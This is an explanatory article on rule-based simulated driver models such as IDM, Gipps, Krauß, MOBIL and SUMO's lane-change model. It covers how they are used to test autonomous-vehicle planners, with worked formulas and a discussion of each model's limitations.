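# Rule-based human driver models in tests of autonomous vehicles

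## How driving software is tested among simulated drivers

A rule-based human driver model is a small set of formulas that simulates how a person drives. The formulas use a car's speed and its distance from the car in front to calculate how hard it should accelerate or brake, and sometimes when it should change lanes. Traffic researchers first used such models to study traffic flow. Engineers now also use them to control the other cars in simulations that test autonomous vehicles.

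These simulations usually test the planner, the part of the driving software that decides the vehicle's path and speed. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built nuPlan, a widely used planner benchmark, from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. A planner in nuPlan receives the positions and speeds of the objects around the vehicle, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. It returns a trajectory, a list of positions and headings for the next few seconds. A separate controller turns the trajectory into motion that a real car could perform. A moment later, the planner receives an updated scene and plans again.

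Developers also test on public roads, with a safety driver ready to take over. This is slow and expensive, and different versions of the software are hard to compare because no two ever meet exactly the same situation (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021, *SimNet*). *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate, based on German figures for fatal accidents, that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show at the 5% significance level that an autonomous vehicle is about twice as good as human-driven ones. Other road users would share the risk during that testing.

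Driving software is first tested in simulated traffic. The planner controls one simulated car, the tested vehicle (papers call it the "ego vehicle"). Anything that controls one of the other vehicles is a simulated driver, and the choice of simulated driver affects what the test can reveal.

### One lane change in three tests

A recording might show a human driver staying behind a slow van while a faster car approaches in the left lane. If researchers replace the human with a planner, the planner might pull out in front of the faster car, into a gap that is big enough provided that car's driver slows down a little.

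The simplest test compares this decision with the recording. The planner sees the scene as the human saw it and proposes a trajectory, and the researchers measure how far that trajectory is from the human's path, usually as an average distance in metres. This is called an open-loop test because the simulation never carries out the proposal. Here the planner scores badly because its trajectory ends one lane to the left of the human's, even though the lane change may have been sensible. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the structural weaknesses of open-loop tests. A deeper weakness, according to the survey, is that the planner is never tested in the situations its own mistakes would lead to, because it faces only those that a competent human got into.

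For *ContinualDrive* (2026), researchers retrained a planner called PlanTF in twelve ways and asked which of the new versions deserved release. Two open-loop checks, based on distance from the recorded driving, each approved six versions, seven different ones in all. All seven scored below the original planner in simulations where the planner's choices took effect, three of them by a statistically detectable margin. Newer open-loop scores that also count collisions and progress predict such results better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between one of these scores and results in simulation, but the comparison covers only eight systems, and the score still ranks some of them in the wrong order.

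In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change the scene it sees next. The simplest way to run one is log replay, which moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. If the tested vehicle pulls into the left lane, where the car behind had a clear road in the recording, that car keeps its speed and hits the tested vehicle from behind. Slight braking can also be enough to cause a collision, and a replayed car will run into a tested vehicle that has stopped for a good reason.

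*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running four planners through the same episodes twice, once with replayed cars and once with cars that follow their recorded path but brake when something blocks it. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. Nearly all the collisions under replay were rear-end ones, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested vehicle. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance, and the planners' ranking did not change. *Apollo World* (2026) similarly reports that responsive simulated drivers removed about 87% of the replay collisions in its ordinary scenes.

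Log replay can also hide faults. When Bergamini and colleagues replaced replayed cars with responsive ones, one planner's rear collisions fell from 60 to 2, but the cases where it failed to get moving rose from 32 to 124. They examined these cases and found that the planner did not set off at an intersection while the cars next to it stood still. Under log replay those cars always moved off, as they had in the recording, and the planner had been starting in response.

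Simulated drivers that respond to the tested vehicle, known as reactive traffic, address the most obvious of these problems. In nuPlan's standard version, each car starts from its recorded position and speed, then follows the centre of its lane. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000, sets the car's acceleration based on its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Pedestrians and cyclists stay on their recorded tracks because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged them too uncooperative to model well.

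In this version, the faster car does not react until the tested vehicle is in front of it, and then it brakes. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that an IDM driver takes no account of vehicles in the next lane, so it ignores the attempt to change lanes and then brakes too hard when the other car merges anyway. A person might have slowed early to make room or sped up to close the gap. The planner faces neither response, so passing the test is little evidence of how it would have coped with them.

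The traffic can also drift far from the original scene. Hagedorn and colleagues list scores for the recorded human's drive, treated as if a planner had produced it. On nuPlan's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers safety, progress and comfort, the human's drive gets 94 among replayed cars and 80 among IDM cars. The same path presumably scores lower among IDM cars because they are no longer where the human saw them, and the recorded drive cannot adjust to them.

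### Where reactive drivers come from

A rule-based driver model uses hand-written formulas to set a simulated car's acceleration and lane changes. The formula for keeping distance is typically the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Some simulations add MOBIL, a lane-change rule that compares the driver's gain in acceleration with the loss imposed on other drivers.

A learned driver gets its behaviour from a model trained on recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation. One example is SMART, which predicts the next half second of motion for every vehicle in the scene. Some researchers now report results for both rule-based and learned drivers. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, tests its planner in log replay, among IDM cars, and among cars controlled by a SMART-based model.

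The remaining source is human volunteers, who sit in driving simulators and steer some of the cars around the tested vehicle. In *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a testbed they built that connects several human drivers. They say most earlier set-ups had room for only one among programmed cars. Volunteers respond as real drivers do, at least as far as the simulator allows, but they are costly and never drive quite the same way twice. Dong and colleagues rate their own testbed "medium" for scale, affordability and reproducibility, and rate SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, "high" for all three.

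Rules became the default more for convenience than for realism. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically use either simple rules or replayed recordings. An IDM driver needs only a handful of numbers and no training, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues spent four days training SMART on a high-end graphics processor. An engineer who wants to know why a rule-based car braked can look at the formula. Rules are also repeatable, so developers can compare software versions directly, which they cannot do in road tests. A learned driver can be repeatable too, but Hagedorn and colleagues had to make SMART always take its most probable next move to achieve this.

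Rule-based drivers rarely crash. If a simulated driver hits the tested vehicle by mistake, the collision can't be used to judge the planner and the episode is spoiled. Karnchanachari and colleagues say that the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) reduces these false collisions and lets scenarios run longer.

A rule-based driver model needs only one formula to keep its distance on a straight road, but junctions, traffic signals and individual manoeuvres each need further rules, which someone has to write and tune.

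### Three complaints about rule-based drivers

Critics tend to raise several objections to rule-based drivers together. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, describe IDM drivers as "predictable, cooperative, and uniform". *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) calls IDM and MOBIL drivers "overly accommodating" and says they lack human diversity. Predictability, excessive cooperation and uniformity are separate faults, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

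One complaint is that the simulated drivers are all alike. In homogeneous traffic they follow the same rule with the same parameters, so they all keep the same distance and aim for the same speed on a given road. A planner can then do well by adapting to that one driver. Distelzweig and colleagues worry most about planners that also trained among IDM cars, since these could have learned the model's patterns. Heterogeneous traffic adds variety by using drivers that differ in parameters, rule or style, but varying only the parameters leaves some behavior unchanged. IDM drivers with different preferred gaps all still brake on time, and none reacts to a car edging over from the next lane.

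Another problem is that the drivers are too orderly. A basic IDM driver knows the exact gap and closing speed at every moment, reacts to them at once and is never distracted. Rahmani and colleagues write that inattention, misjudgement and overload are the main causes of real crashes, so a planner tested only among attentive drivers has not faced the situations in which crashes tend to start. An engineer could fix this without adding any variety, by giving every driver the same delayed reaction. Switching to learned drivers does not automatically fix it, because the recordings they learn from seldom contain accidents.

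The hardest complaint to settle is that simulated drivers do not respond to the tested vehicle as people do. Recordings give limited help because they show how a driver responded to what happened, but not how the same driver would have responded to something else. Wang and colleagues warn that a driver model can produce human-like paths and still fail to interact properly. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), for example, a learned driver model called CATK matched recorded driving better than SMART, another learned model, but reacted slightly worse when the tested vehicle departed from the recording.

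Simulated drivers that respond unrealistically can make a planner look better or worse than it is. If they give way too readily, a planner can do well by forcing its way in. If they ignore cars in the next lane, a planner that signals and waits for someone to make room may wait forever, although a human driver might have let it in.

### Unusual and irrational driving

Hagedorn and colleagues include "irrational (human-like) behavior" among the things that rule-based traffic can miss. In *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019) say that irrational behaviour typically appears as "dangerous and unusual driving motions". Their examples include a driver who cuts in dangerously to reach a lane sooner, a novice who brakes unnecessarily, and a driver who has not noticed what is around the car.

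This conflates how someone drives with why they drive that way, and the why matters more to someone building a test. Defined by its cause, driving is irrational when it departs from well-informed, consistent choice, whether through misperception, late reaction, impairment or inconsistent risk-taking. The inattentive driver is irrational in this sense, but the driver who cuts in may not be. If they have judged the gap correctly and would take the same risk tomorrow for the same gain, they are aggressive, and perhaps dangerous, but their choice is consistent and well informed. The novice could be irrational or not, depending on whether they misjudge distances or just like a wide margin.

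In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), each driver has a plan and a threshold for acceptable risk, and changes the plan when the risk they perceive rises above the threshold. Drivers settle for a plan that keeps the risk acceptable rather than constantly searching for the best one. Those with a low threshold give way early, while those with a high threshold carry on and benefit when the other driver backs down. The model therefore produces some pushy driving even though its drivers choose consistently and don't misread the road.

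Irrational driving can also be cautious. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) describes a study that asked drivers whether they would accelerate or stop at a light that might turn red. When the light rarely turned red, accelerating was the better choice, but people preferred to stop. The paper suggests that they overestimated both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it. Stopping would not look dangerous or odd to an observer, but the driver behind may well not expect it.

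Aggressive drivers and drivers who misperceive the road have to be simulated differently. The ordinary formula can produce an aggressive driver with a shorter gap and a higher preferred speed. Simulating a driver who misperceives requires altering the formula's inputs, such as by adding a delay or an error in the perceived distance. A test full of aggressive IDM drivers therefore does not address the complaint that simulated drivers are too orderly.

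Developers run these tests to learn how the planner will behave around people. There is little direct evidence of when a pass or a failure among rule-based drivers would also occur among human drivers, because nobody can rerun hundreds of identical episodes with a person driving every car. Li and colleagues state that the match between their reactive traffic and real driving is untested. Researchers mostly rely on indirect checks, in which they compare simulated drivers with recordings of people, or replace the simulated drivers and see whether the same planners still do well.

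## Writing the car-following rule

A car-following rule sets a simulated driver's speed or acceleration according to what the car in front is doing. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,458 citations of the paper that introduced it, more than for any other car-following model it compares.

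Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published that paper, *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, in 2000. Their formula for a driver's acceleration is

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)^2]

where

s* = s0 + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car in front, and Δv is the closing speed, which is positive when the driver is catching up. These three values change from moment to moment, while the other symbols are parameters that stay fixed for a given driver.

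| Parameter | Meaning | Original value | Worked example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v0 | speed the driver wants on an empty road | 120 km/h (33 m/s) | 30 m/s |
| T | time gap the driver wants to the car in front | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |
| s0 | smallest gap, kept even when stationary | 2 m | 2 m |
| a | strongest acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

The exponent 4 is also adjustable, but Treiber and colleagues used 4 throughout. Their value for a is low. A driver with that setting takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h. An average car can do this in 10 to 20 seconds, but they considered the slower acceleration typical of everyday driving. The values of a, b and s0 in the last column are typical ones from a textbook chapter, *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*.

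The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an empty road. A driver accelerates at the rate a from rest, at 94% of a at half the desired speed, and not at all at the desired speed. The last term describes braking and depends on the ratio of the desired gap, s*, to the actual gap, s. Because the formula squares this ratio, halving s makes the braking term four times as large.

The desired gap is the sum of the gap s0 that the driver wants when stationary, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and an allowance for closing in on the car ahead. At a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind a car doing the same speed, the allowance is zero and the desired gap is 2 + 30 = 32 m. The driver settles further back, at 35.7 m, because at 32 m the braking term equals 1, which cancels the 1 at the start of the bracket and leaves the speed term, about 0.2, still slowing the car.

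The closing-speed allowance makes the driver brake sensibly for a stationary queue. Suppose the driver is doing 20 m/s and the queue is 200 m away. Steady braking at v²/(2s) = 1.0 m/s² would stop the car just in time. With the closing-speed allowance alone, the formula gives the square of that figure divided by b, or about 0.7 m/s². This is too little, so the braking needed rises as the queue gets nearer. If the driver were still doing 20 m/s at 100 m, stopping would need 2.0 m/s² and the formula would give 2.7 m/s². This is more than enough, so the braking needed would fall. In both cases, the braking needed moves towards the comfortable value b. Treiber and colleagues point out that this correction depends on squaring the ratio, and that with an exponent of 1 or less it disappears and collisions become possible.

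### A car cuts in 15 m ahead

*Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* uses the IDM to simulate cars with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a car's distance from the one ahead. The paper notes that braking stays within the comfortable value in nearly all situations, with exceptions such as when another car cuts in close ahead.

Suppose an IDM driver is doing 20 m/s and the tested vehicle pulls in 15 m ahead at the same speed. The desired gap is still 32 m, so the braking term is (32/15)² = 4.55. Subtracting it from the 0.80 left by the first two terms gives −3.7 m/s². The driver brakes at about two and a half times the comfortable value, even though the cars are not getting any closer.

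If the tested vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s instead, the closing-speed allowance adds 41 m and the desired gap becomes 73 m, nearly five times the actual gap. The formula then gives braking of 22.8 m/s², but ordinary tyres on a dry road can deliver only about 8 to 10 m/s².

If the tested vehicle holds its speed, braking at 5²/(2 × 15) = 0.83 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. The IDM's figure is about 27 times higher, partly because the formula adds the two parts of the desired gap before squaring the sum. On their own, the ordinary following distance would contribute 4.6 to the braking term and the closing-speed allowance 7.4. The remaining 11.6 is the cross term in that square.

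Simulators deal with this by capping the braking. Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, report that SUMO and another traffic simulator, Aimsun, clip values that would otherwise grow without limit. With a cap of 8 m/s², the driver in the example matches the tested vehicle's speed in under a second and loses less than 2 m of the gap. The acceleration log shows alarmingly hard braking during the merge, but there is no collision.

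Albeaik and colleagues proved that an uncapped IDM driver never reaches the car in front, for as long as the equations have a solution. A cap on braking removes that guarantee, because the driver may be unable to brake hard enough. With a gap of 15 m, a driver limited to 8 m/s² can eliminate a speed difference of about 15 m/s before contact, while one limited to 3 m/s² can eliminate only 9.5 m/s. Test designers therefore have to choose the cap deliberately and report it, since the same careless merge can end in a collision under one cap and not under another. The simulator also needs a separate check for overlapping cars, because the equations don't register contact. In one example from Albeaik and colleagues, a follower with capped braking drives through its leader and comes out in front.

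Another approach is to make the rule itself react more mildly to cut-ins. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) does this by adding a constant-acceleration heuristic, while keeping the driver essentially crash-free. The heuristic assumes that the car in front will keep its current acceleration. Under that assumption, the slower cut-in requires only the 0.83 m/s² of braking calculated above.

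### What an IDM driver cannot do

The only traffic information an IDM driver uses is the gap and closing speed to one car, the one ahead, and the model's only output is an acceleration along the lane. Most of the model's limitations follow directly from this.

The formula has no term for the next lane, so the driver cannot anticipate a merge. Before the cut-in, the driver in the example might have had an empty road ahead and been accelerating at 0.8 m/s². When the tested vehicle becomes the car in front, the computed acceleration jumps from +0.8 to −22.8 m/s² in one simulation step. The textbook chapter lists smooth changes in acceleration among the properties the IDM should have. The IDM has this property only as long as the gap changes smoothly.

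The IDM driver starts braking well before it reaches a stationary queue because the model allows for closing speed. But it responds only to the vehicle directly in front, so if traffic is stopping three cars ahead, it does not react to this until the car in front slows down.

The driver also cannot react late or misjudge a distance. The textbook chapter concludes that the IDM is closer to adaptive cruise control than to a human driver. The only delay is a small one from the simulation, which holds each acceleration until the next time step. Zhou and colleagues note that a long time step can represent a limited attention span.

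The IDM driver can't steer either. If braking won't prevent a collision, a person may swerve onto the shoulder, but the IDM driver continues down the lane. Changing lanes requires another rule, such as MOBIL. The basic formula also has no memory, so a driver whom the tested vehicle has just cut off three times responds to the fourth attempt exactly as it did to the first.

Zhou and colleagues say that the collision-free design makes the IDM "not suitable for evaluating driving safety", and that the same is true of any car-following model with this property. If the simulated drivers cannot crash into one another by design, the absence of crashes among them is not evidence that the traffic is safe. A planner test with IDM cars can still catch mistakes that make the tested vehicle run into one of them, but it will rarely catch mistakes that should have resulted in an IDM car running into the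 tested vehicle.

### Choosing a safe speed instead

Two older rules start from a speed instead of an acceleration. Gipps (1981), in *A behavioural car-following model for computer simulation*, assumed that drivers set limits on how hard they are willing to brake and accelerate. The textbook chapter gives a simplified version. The driver allows for the worst case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes to a standstill at the rate b. The driver notices after a reaction time τ and then also brakes at b. The safe speed is the highest speed from which the driver would still stop at least s0 short of the other car:

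v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + v_l² + 2b(s − s0))

where v_l is the speed of the car in front. At each step, the driver takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the desired speed, and the speed reachable by accelerating at a. The simulation moves forward in steps of τ, so the reaction time is part of the rule. In everyday driving the result is jerky. The car accelerates at a, holds its speed or brakes at b, with nothing in between, and the chapter calls this "robotic".

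The rule in Krauß (1998), *Microscopic Modeling of Traffic Flow*, rests on the same idea. *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models* writes its safe speed as

v_safe = v_l + (g − v_l τ) / (v̄/b + τ)

where g is the gap and v̄ is the average of the two cars' speeds. The driver again takes the lowest of the three speeds. The rule then subtracts a random amount, up to a limit set by the user, which Krauß introduced to represent imperfect driving.

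This randomness can make the driver dawdle, but it never makes the driver exceed the safe speed, as an inattentive person might. It is therefore useful for starting traffic jams but much less useful for testing how a planner copes when the driver behind is looking at a phone. According to *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models*, the formal guarantee against crashes covers the rule without random slowing and with time steps no longer than τ.

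The table below compares the three rules on the same cut-in, with τ = 1.5 s, b = 1.5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 2 m, which is subtracted from g in Krauß's rule. With these values, drivers using the Gipps and Krauß rules keep a gap of 32 m at a steady 20 m/s, close to the IDM driver's 35.7 m.

| Rule | Braking when the merging car is doing 20 m/s | Braking when it is doing 15 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
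| IDM, no cap | 3.7 m/s² | 22.8 m/s² |
| Gipps, simplified | 0.8 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Krauß, no random slowing | 0.8 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |

The IDM figures are for the first instant and the others are averages over a 1.5-second step, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is still large. Behind the slower car, a driver using the Gipps or Krauß rule drops to just over 14 m/s in one step, slightly below the other car's speed, and lets the gap recover gradually. The IDM driver's braking depends on how far the gap falls short of the desired one, and here the gap is only 15 m and the desired gap is 73 m. Random slowing changes the Krauß result only a little. If the largest random reduction is 0.5 m/s, braking behind the car travelling at 20 m/s is between 0.8 and 1.1 m/s².

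So the choice of rule can change the simulated reaction roughly sixfold, even with similar settings. All three drivers still brake and let the tested vehicle in. Determining which reaction is closest to a person's requires recordings of real cut-ins.

### Faults in the IDM formula

Some of the IDM's odd behaviour comes from its algebra rather than from how people drive. Whoever writes the simulator has to deal with it, especially if cars change lanes.

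The original formula can make a driver brake hard for a car that is pulling away. Suppose an IDM driver is travelling at 20 m/s when a car overtakes at 30 m/s and moves in 15 m ahead. The closing speed is −10 m/s and the closing-speed allowance is −82 m, which makes the desired gap −50 m. The formula squares this gap, which removes the minus sign, so the driver brakes at about 10 m/s². Later versions, including those in the textbook chapter and in Zhou and colleagues, prevent this by keeping the desired gap from falling below s0. With that change, the driver accelerates at almost 0.8 m/s².

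The formula can also make cars reverse. If a stationary driver has a gap of 1.5 m and s0 is 2 m, the acceleration is 1 − (2/1.5)² = −0.78 m/s², so the car backs up to widen the gap. Albeaik and colleagues found a worse case, in which the reversing speed heads towards infinity after about one second. The speed term has an even exponent, so its sign is the same whichever way the car is moving. Once a car is reversing faster than its desired speed, this term makes it reverse faster still. Their example uses a desired speed of only 1 m/s and a gap of 1 m, which is far from ordinary driving. But they warn that awkward starting positions may be common in simulations with lane changes and on-ramps, where another car can suddenly appear less than s0 ahead.

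They compared several repairs:

- Keeping the desired gap at or above s0 does not help here, because a stationary driver with less than s0 still gets a negative acceleration.
- Treating every negative speed as zero keeps the car still, but the speed inside the calculation goes on falling and has to climb back to zero before the car can move. The driver therefore sets off too late and leaves a large gap.
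- Fading out the braking term as the car comes to a stop lets the driver set off promptly, but somebody has to choose the speed at which the fading begins.
- Setting the acceleration to zero whenever the car is stationary and the gap is below s0 also works and needs no extra parameter.

The last two gave almost identical results in their simulations. The last is the simpler one to build.

Other faults concern the desired speed. If a driver doing 30 m/s on an empty road enters a zone where the desired speed is 15 m/s, the formula gives 1 − 2⁴ = −15 m/s², which is emergency braking. A driver slightly below the desired speed leaves too large a gap. At 28 m/s, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, the steady gap is about 90 m, or roughly three seconds, although T is 1.5 s. Zhou and colleagues describe two variants that correct these gaps, IDM+ and the Improved IDM. The Improved IDM also removes the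 excessive braking above the desired speed.

The length of the time step matters too. Braking at 22.8 m/s² for a single one-second step would take a car from 20 m/s to −2.8 m/s. Zhou and colleagues report a comparison of four ways of advancing the simulation, which favoured the "ballistic" method for practical use. This method holds the acceleration constant during the step and moves the car at the average of its old and new speeds. The more elaborate fourth-order Runge-Kutta method is normally far more accurate, but loses that advantage when cars change lanes, because the gap then changes abruptly.

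### Rules made for traffic jams

These rules were written to study traffic, not to test vehicles. Gipps wanted to predict how changes to a road would affect traffic flow, Krauß wanted to explain the different kinds of congestion, and Treiber and colleagues wanted to reproduce the jams that form at bottlenecks on German motorways. By contrast, in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) included rule-based drivers among the models that controlled the cars around an autonomous vehicle as it learned to drive on a simulated motorway.

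The rules work well for their original purpose, simulating traffic. Treiber and colleagues simulated stretches of motorway up to 13 km long, using only the traffic flows and speeds measured at the two ends. The IDM reproduced the main features of several complicated jams between them, including stop-and-go waves that travelled backwards at about 15 km/h. They needed to adjust only one parameter, the time gap T. Gipps reported that his model reproduced the characteristics of real traffic flow when he gave its parameters realistic values.

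A model can reproduce a traffic jam without simulating individual drivers realistically. Treiber and colleagues simulated an incident that closed a lane near Frankfurt. On the real road, drivers in the closed lane had to force or negotiate their way into the next one, and such encounters matter most in a planner test. The simulation left them out. It had a single lane, and the IDM drivers kept a longer time gap near the incident, at first 5 seconds instead of 1.6. A jam still formed, and it grew and dissolved much as the real one had, although its waves came about every 3 minutes instead of every 8.

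Treiber and colleagues also reproduced their observations with a model that has no individual drivers and treats traffic rather like a gas, with a density and a flow. They reasonably concluded that neither lane changes nor differences between drivers are necessary to explain the basic mechanism of these jams. For the same reason, a model that reproduces the jams may still represent lane changes or drivers incorrectly.

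Krauß similarly warns about the standard check on a traffic model, which is to plot the flow of traffic against its density and compare the curve with measurements. The speed on an empty road, the density of a standing queue and the maximum flow largely determine how the curve looks. The first two mainly set its scale, and most models have a parameter that can adjust the third. Virtually every collision-free model therefore appears to pass, so the check does little to distinguish valid models from invalid ones.

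Even for jams, the IDM matches real traffic only partly. In experiments with lines of 25 and 51 cars, fluctuations grew quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly further back. According to Zhou and colleagues, fluctuations in the IDM instead grow faster further back. Versions with random variation in the driving can reproduce the pattern seen in the experiments.

Treiber and colleagues also had only one-minute averages to work from, recorded by detectors typically about a kilometre apart. A driver's reaction to a cut-in is over in a few seconds, so these averages would hardly show whether the driver had braked at 1 m/s² or 8 m/s².

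## Adding lane changes, and what common simulators run

To overtake or merge, simulated drivers need a lane-change rule as well as a car-following rule. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published one of the best known, MOBIL, in 2007. It uses the car-following rule to predict how a lane change would affect the acceleration of the driver and of the cars behind.

Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, write MOBIL as two tests, and the driver changes lane only if both hold:

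a′_n ≥ −b_safe

(a′_c − a_c) + p [(a′_n − a_n) + (a′_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

Here a is a car's acceleration now and a′ is its acceleration after the change. The driver considering the change is c, the new follower (the car that would be behind in the new lane) is n, and the old follower (the car behind in the present lane) is o.

The first test is whether the new follower can avoid braking harder than the safe limit, b_safe. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, set this limit at about 4 m/s². The second test is whether the change is worthwhile. The two followers' gains and losses are added together and multiplied by a politeness factor, p. The sum of this result and the driver's own gain must exceed a small threshold, Δa_th.

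Suppose a lane change would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 1.2 and raise the old follower's by 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. The two followers' combined acceleration would fall by 1.0 m/s².

- At p = 0 the total is 0.8, and the driver changes lane.
- At p = 0.5 it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the driver still changes lane.
- At p = 1 it is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the driver stays.

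The decision flips at p = 0.7. The new follower's −1.2 m/s² is a change in acceleration, so it isn't enough to show whether the lane change passes the safety test. If that car was holding a steady speed, it would now brake at 1.2 m/s², well within the limit. If it was already braking at 3 m/s², it would have to brake at 4.2 m/s², and the lane change would fail the safety test at any value of p.

MOBIL stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", a name that describes the rule only at p = 1. At p = 0, the driver ignores everyone else's gains and losses, and only the safe limit protects the car behind. p is typically between 0 and 0.5. Treiber and Kesting note that most other lane-change models correspond to p = 0. They also describe an optional bias toward one lane, for countries where traffic must keep right.

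### How large a gap a MOBIL driver needs

The car-following rule determines the smallest gap that passes the safety test, and this gap depends heavily on the two cars' speeds. The table gives the gap when the new follower is an IDM driver doing 20 m/s with the parameters from the worked example in the previous section.

| Speed of the car changing lane | Smallest gap, safe limit 4 m/s² | Smallest gap, safe limit 2 m/s² |
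| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m/s | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |
| 20 m/s | 14.6 m | 19.1 m |
| 15 m/s | 33.2 m | 43.5 m |

The first row assumes the corrected IDM, whose desired gap never falls below s0. It allows a gap of under a metre because the car in front is pulling away, although few drivers would change lanes into a gap that small.

The last row matters more for testing a planner. The IDM brakes too hard in response to cut-ins, as Treiber and Kesting acknowledge, and MOBIL uses that exaggerated braking to predict the follower's response. A driver doing 15 m/s therefore refuses any gap under 33 m, although at 33 m the follower could avoid contact by braking at only 0.4 m/s². In the previous section, the tested vehicle pulled in 15 m ahead of a car that was 5 m/s faster. No simulated driver using MOBIL with these settings would do the same to the tested vehicle, so a planner can pass every test in such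 traffic without encountering a badly judged cut-in.

The forecast also assumes that the tested vehicle will respond like an IDM driver. According to a comment in highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, the simulator applies the IDM to any car behind, whether or not that car uses it. If the tested vehicle's planner brakes later than the IDM predicts, the lane change is riskier than forecast.

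Small differences in the safe limit can reverse a decision. Kesting and colleagues use the same limit to decide whether a driver stops for an amber light. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 50 m from the light, would have to start braking at about 3.6 m/s². The driver stops if the limit is 4 m/s² but goes through if it is 2 m/s².

### What MOBIL leaves out

Kesting and colleagues divide a lane change into three stages. At the strategic stage, the driver picks a lane that suits the route, such as the lane for the next exit. At the tactical stage, the driver prepares by speeding up or slowing down, and drivers in the other lane may make room. At the operational stage, the driver decides whether to move over now. MOBIL covers only the operational stage. Treiber and Kesting left out the other two to keep the model as simple as possible.

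Most of the interaction between drivers during a merge happens in the tactical stage. A MOBIL driver does not signal, and an IDM driver in the next lane would not respond if it did. Neither can negotiate, for instance by edging towards the line to see whether the other gives way. The politeness factor does not add this behaviour, because it affects only a driver's decisions about its own lane changes. Even a driver with p = 1, which will decline to cut in front of the tested vehicle, will never slow down to let it in.

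The rule doesn't model hesitation or abandoned lane changes either. It compares accelerations at a single moment and has no memory, so a simulated driver starts to change lanes as soon as the gain exceeds the threshold. It also compares the present situation with a completed change, leaving out the seconds a real car spends partly in both lanes. A planner tested in this traffic never has to judge whether a car drifting towards the line will cross it or return to the middle of its lane.

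Simulators can add some of these steps around MOBIL or use a different rule altogether. The driver behavior a planner encounters therefore depends on the simulator's code, including its default parameter values.

### SUMO

According to SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, the simulator's default drivers follow a modified version of Krauß's rule and change lanes by a model called LC2013, rather than using the IDM or MOBIL. The modifications keep the rule safe when cars differ in how hard they can brake, and when the simulator updates positions with the ballistic method. The IDM is one of 16 car-following options, and according to the documentation, its default parameters make drivers very conservative about the gaps they accept when changing lanes.

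LC2013 covers more of a lane change than MOBIL does. Its developer, Jakob Erdmann, ranks the reasons for changing lane in this order: an urgent need to follow the route, helping others to follow theirs, keeping up the desired speed, obeying the keep-right rule, and avoiding an urgent change later. If a car cannot change yet, the model requests a speed adjustment, which the next speed calculation takes into account. Neighbouring cars can also adapt their speed, so a SUMO driver may make room before the other car moves across.

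Whether the tested vehicle benefits from this depends on how the planner is connected. SUMO has a command that lets an outside program place a vehicle at an exact position. If the planner moves the tested vehicle that way, LC2013 may not receive any signal that the vehicle is about to change lanes, and the other drivers then have no request to respond to. Anyone building such a test should check this before concluding that the drivers are uncooperative.

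By default, lane changes in SUMO are instantaneous. SUMO's *SublaneModel* describes two alternatives. The first sets a duration for the change, during which the car moves sideways at constant speed. The second divides each lane into strips, which lets vehicles straddle a line or drive close to vehicles beside them, but slows the simulation.

SUMO's drivers differ from one another by default. The simulator multiplies the speed limit by a separate factor for each driver, and about 95% of drivers aim for 80% to 120% of the limit. Before version 1.0.0 the default spread was zero, so the same input file could produce uniform desired speeds in an old version and varied ones in a new version. Drivers also slow down at random, by an amount that depends on an imperfection setting, which ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.5.

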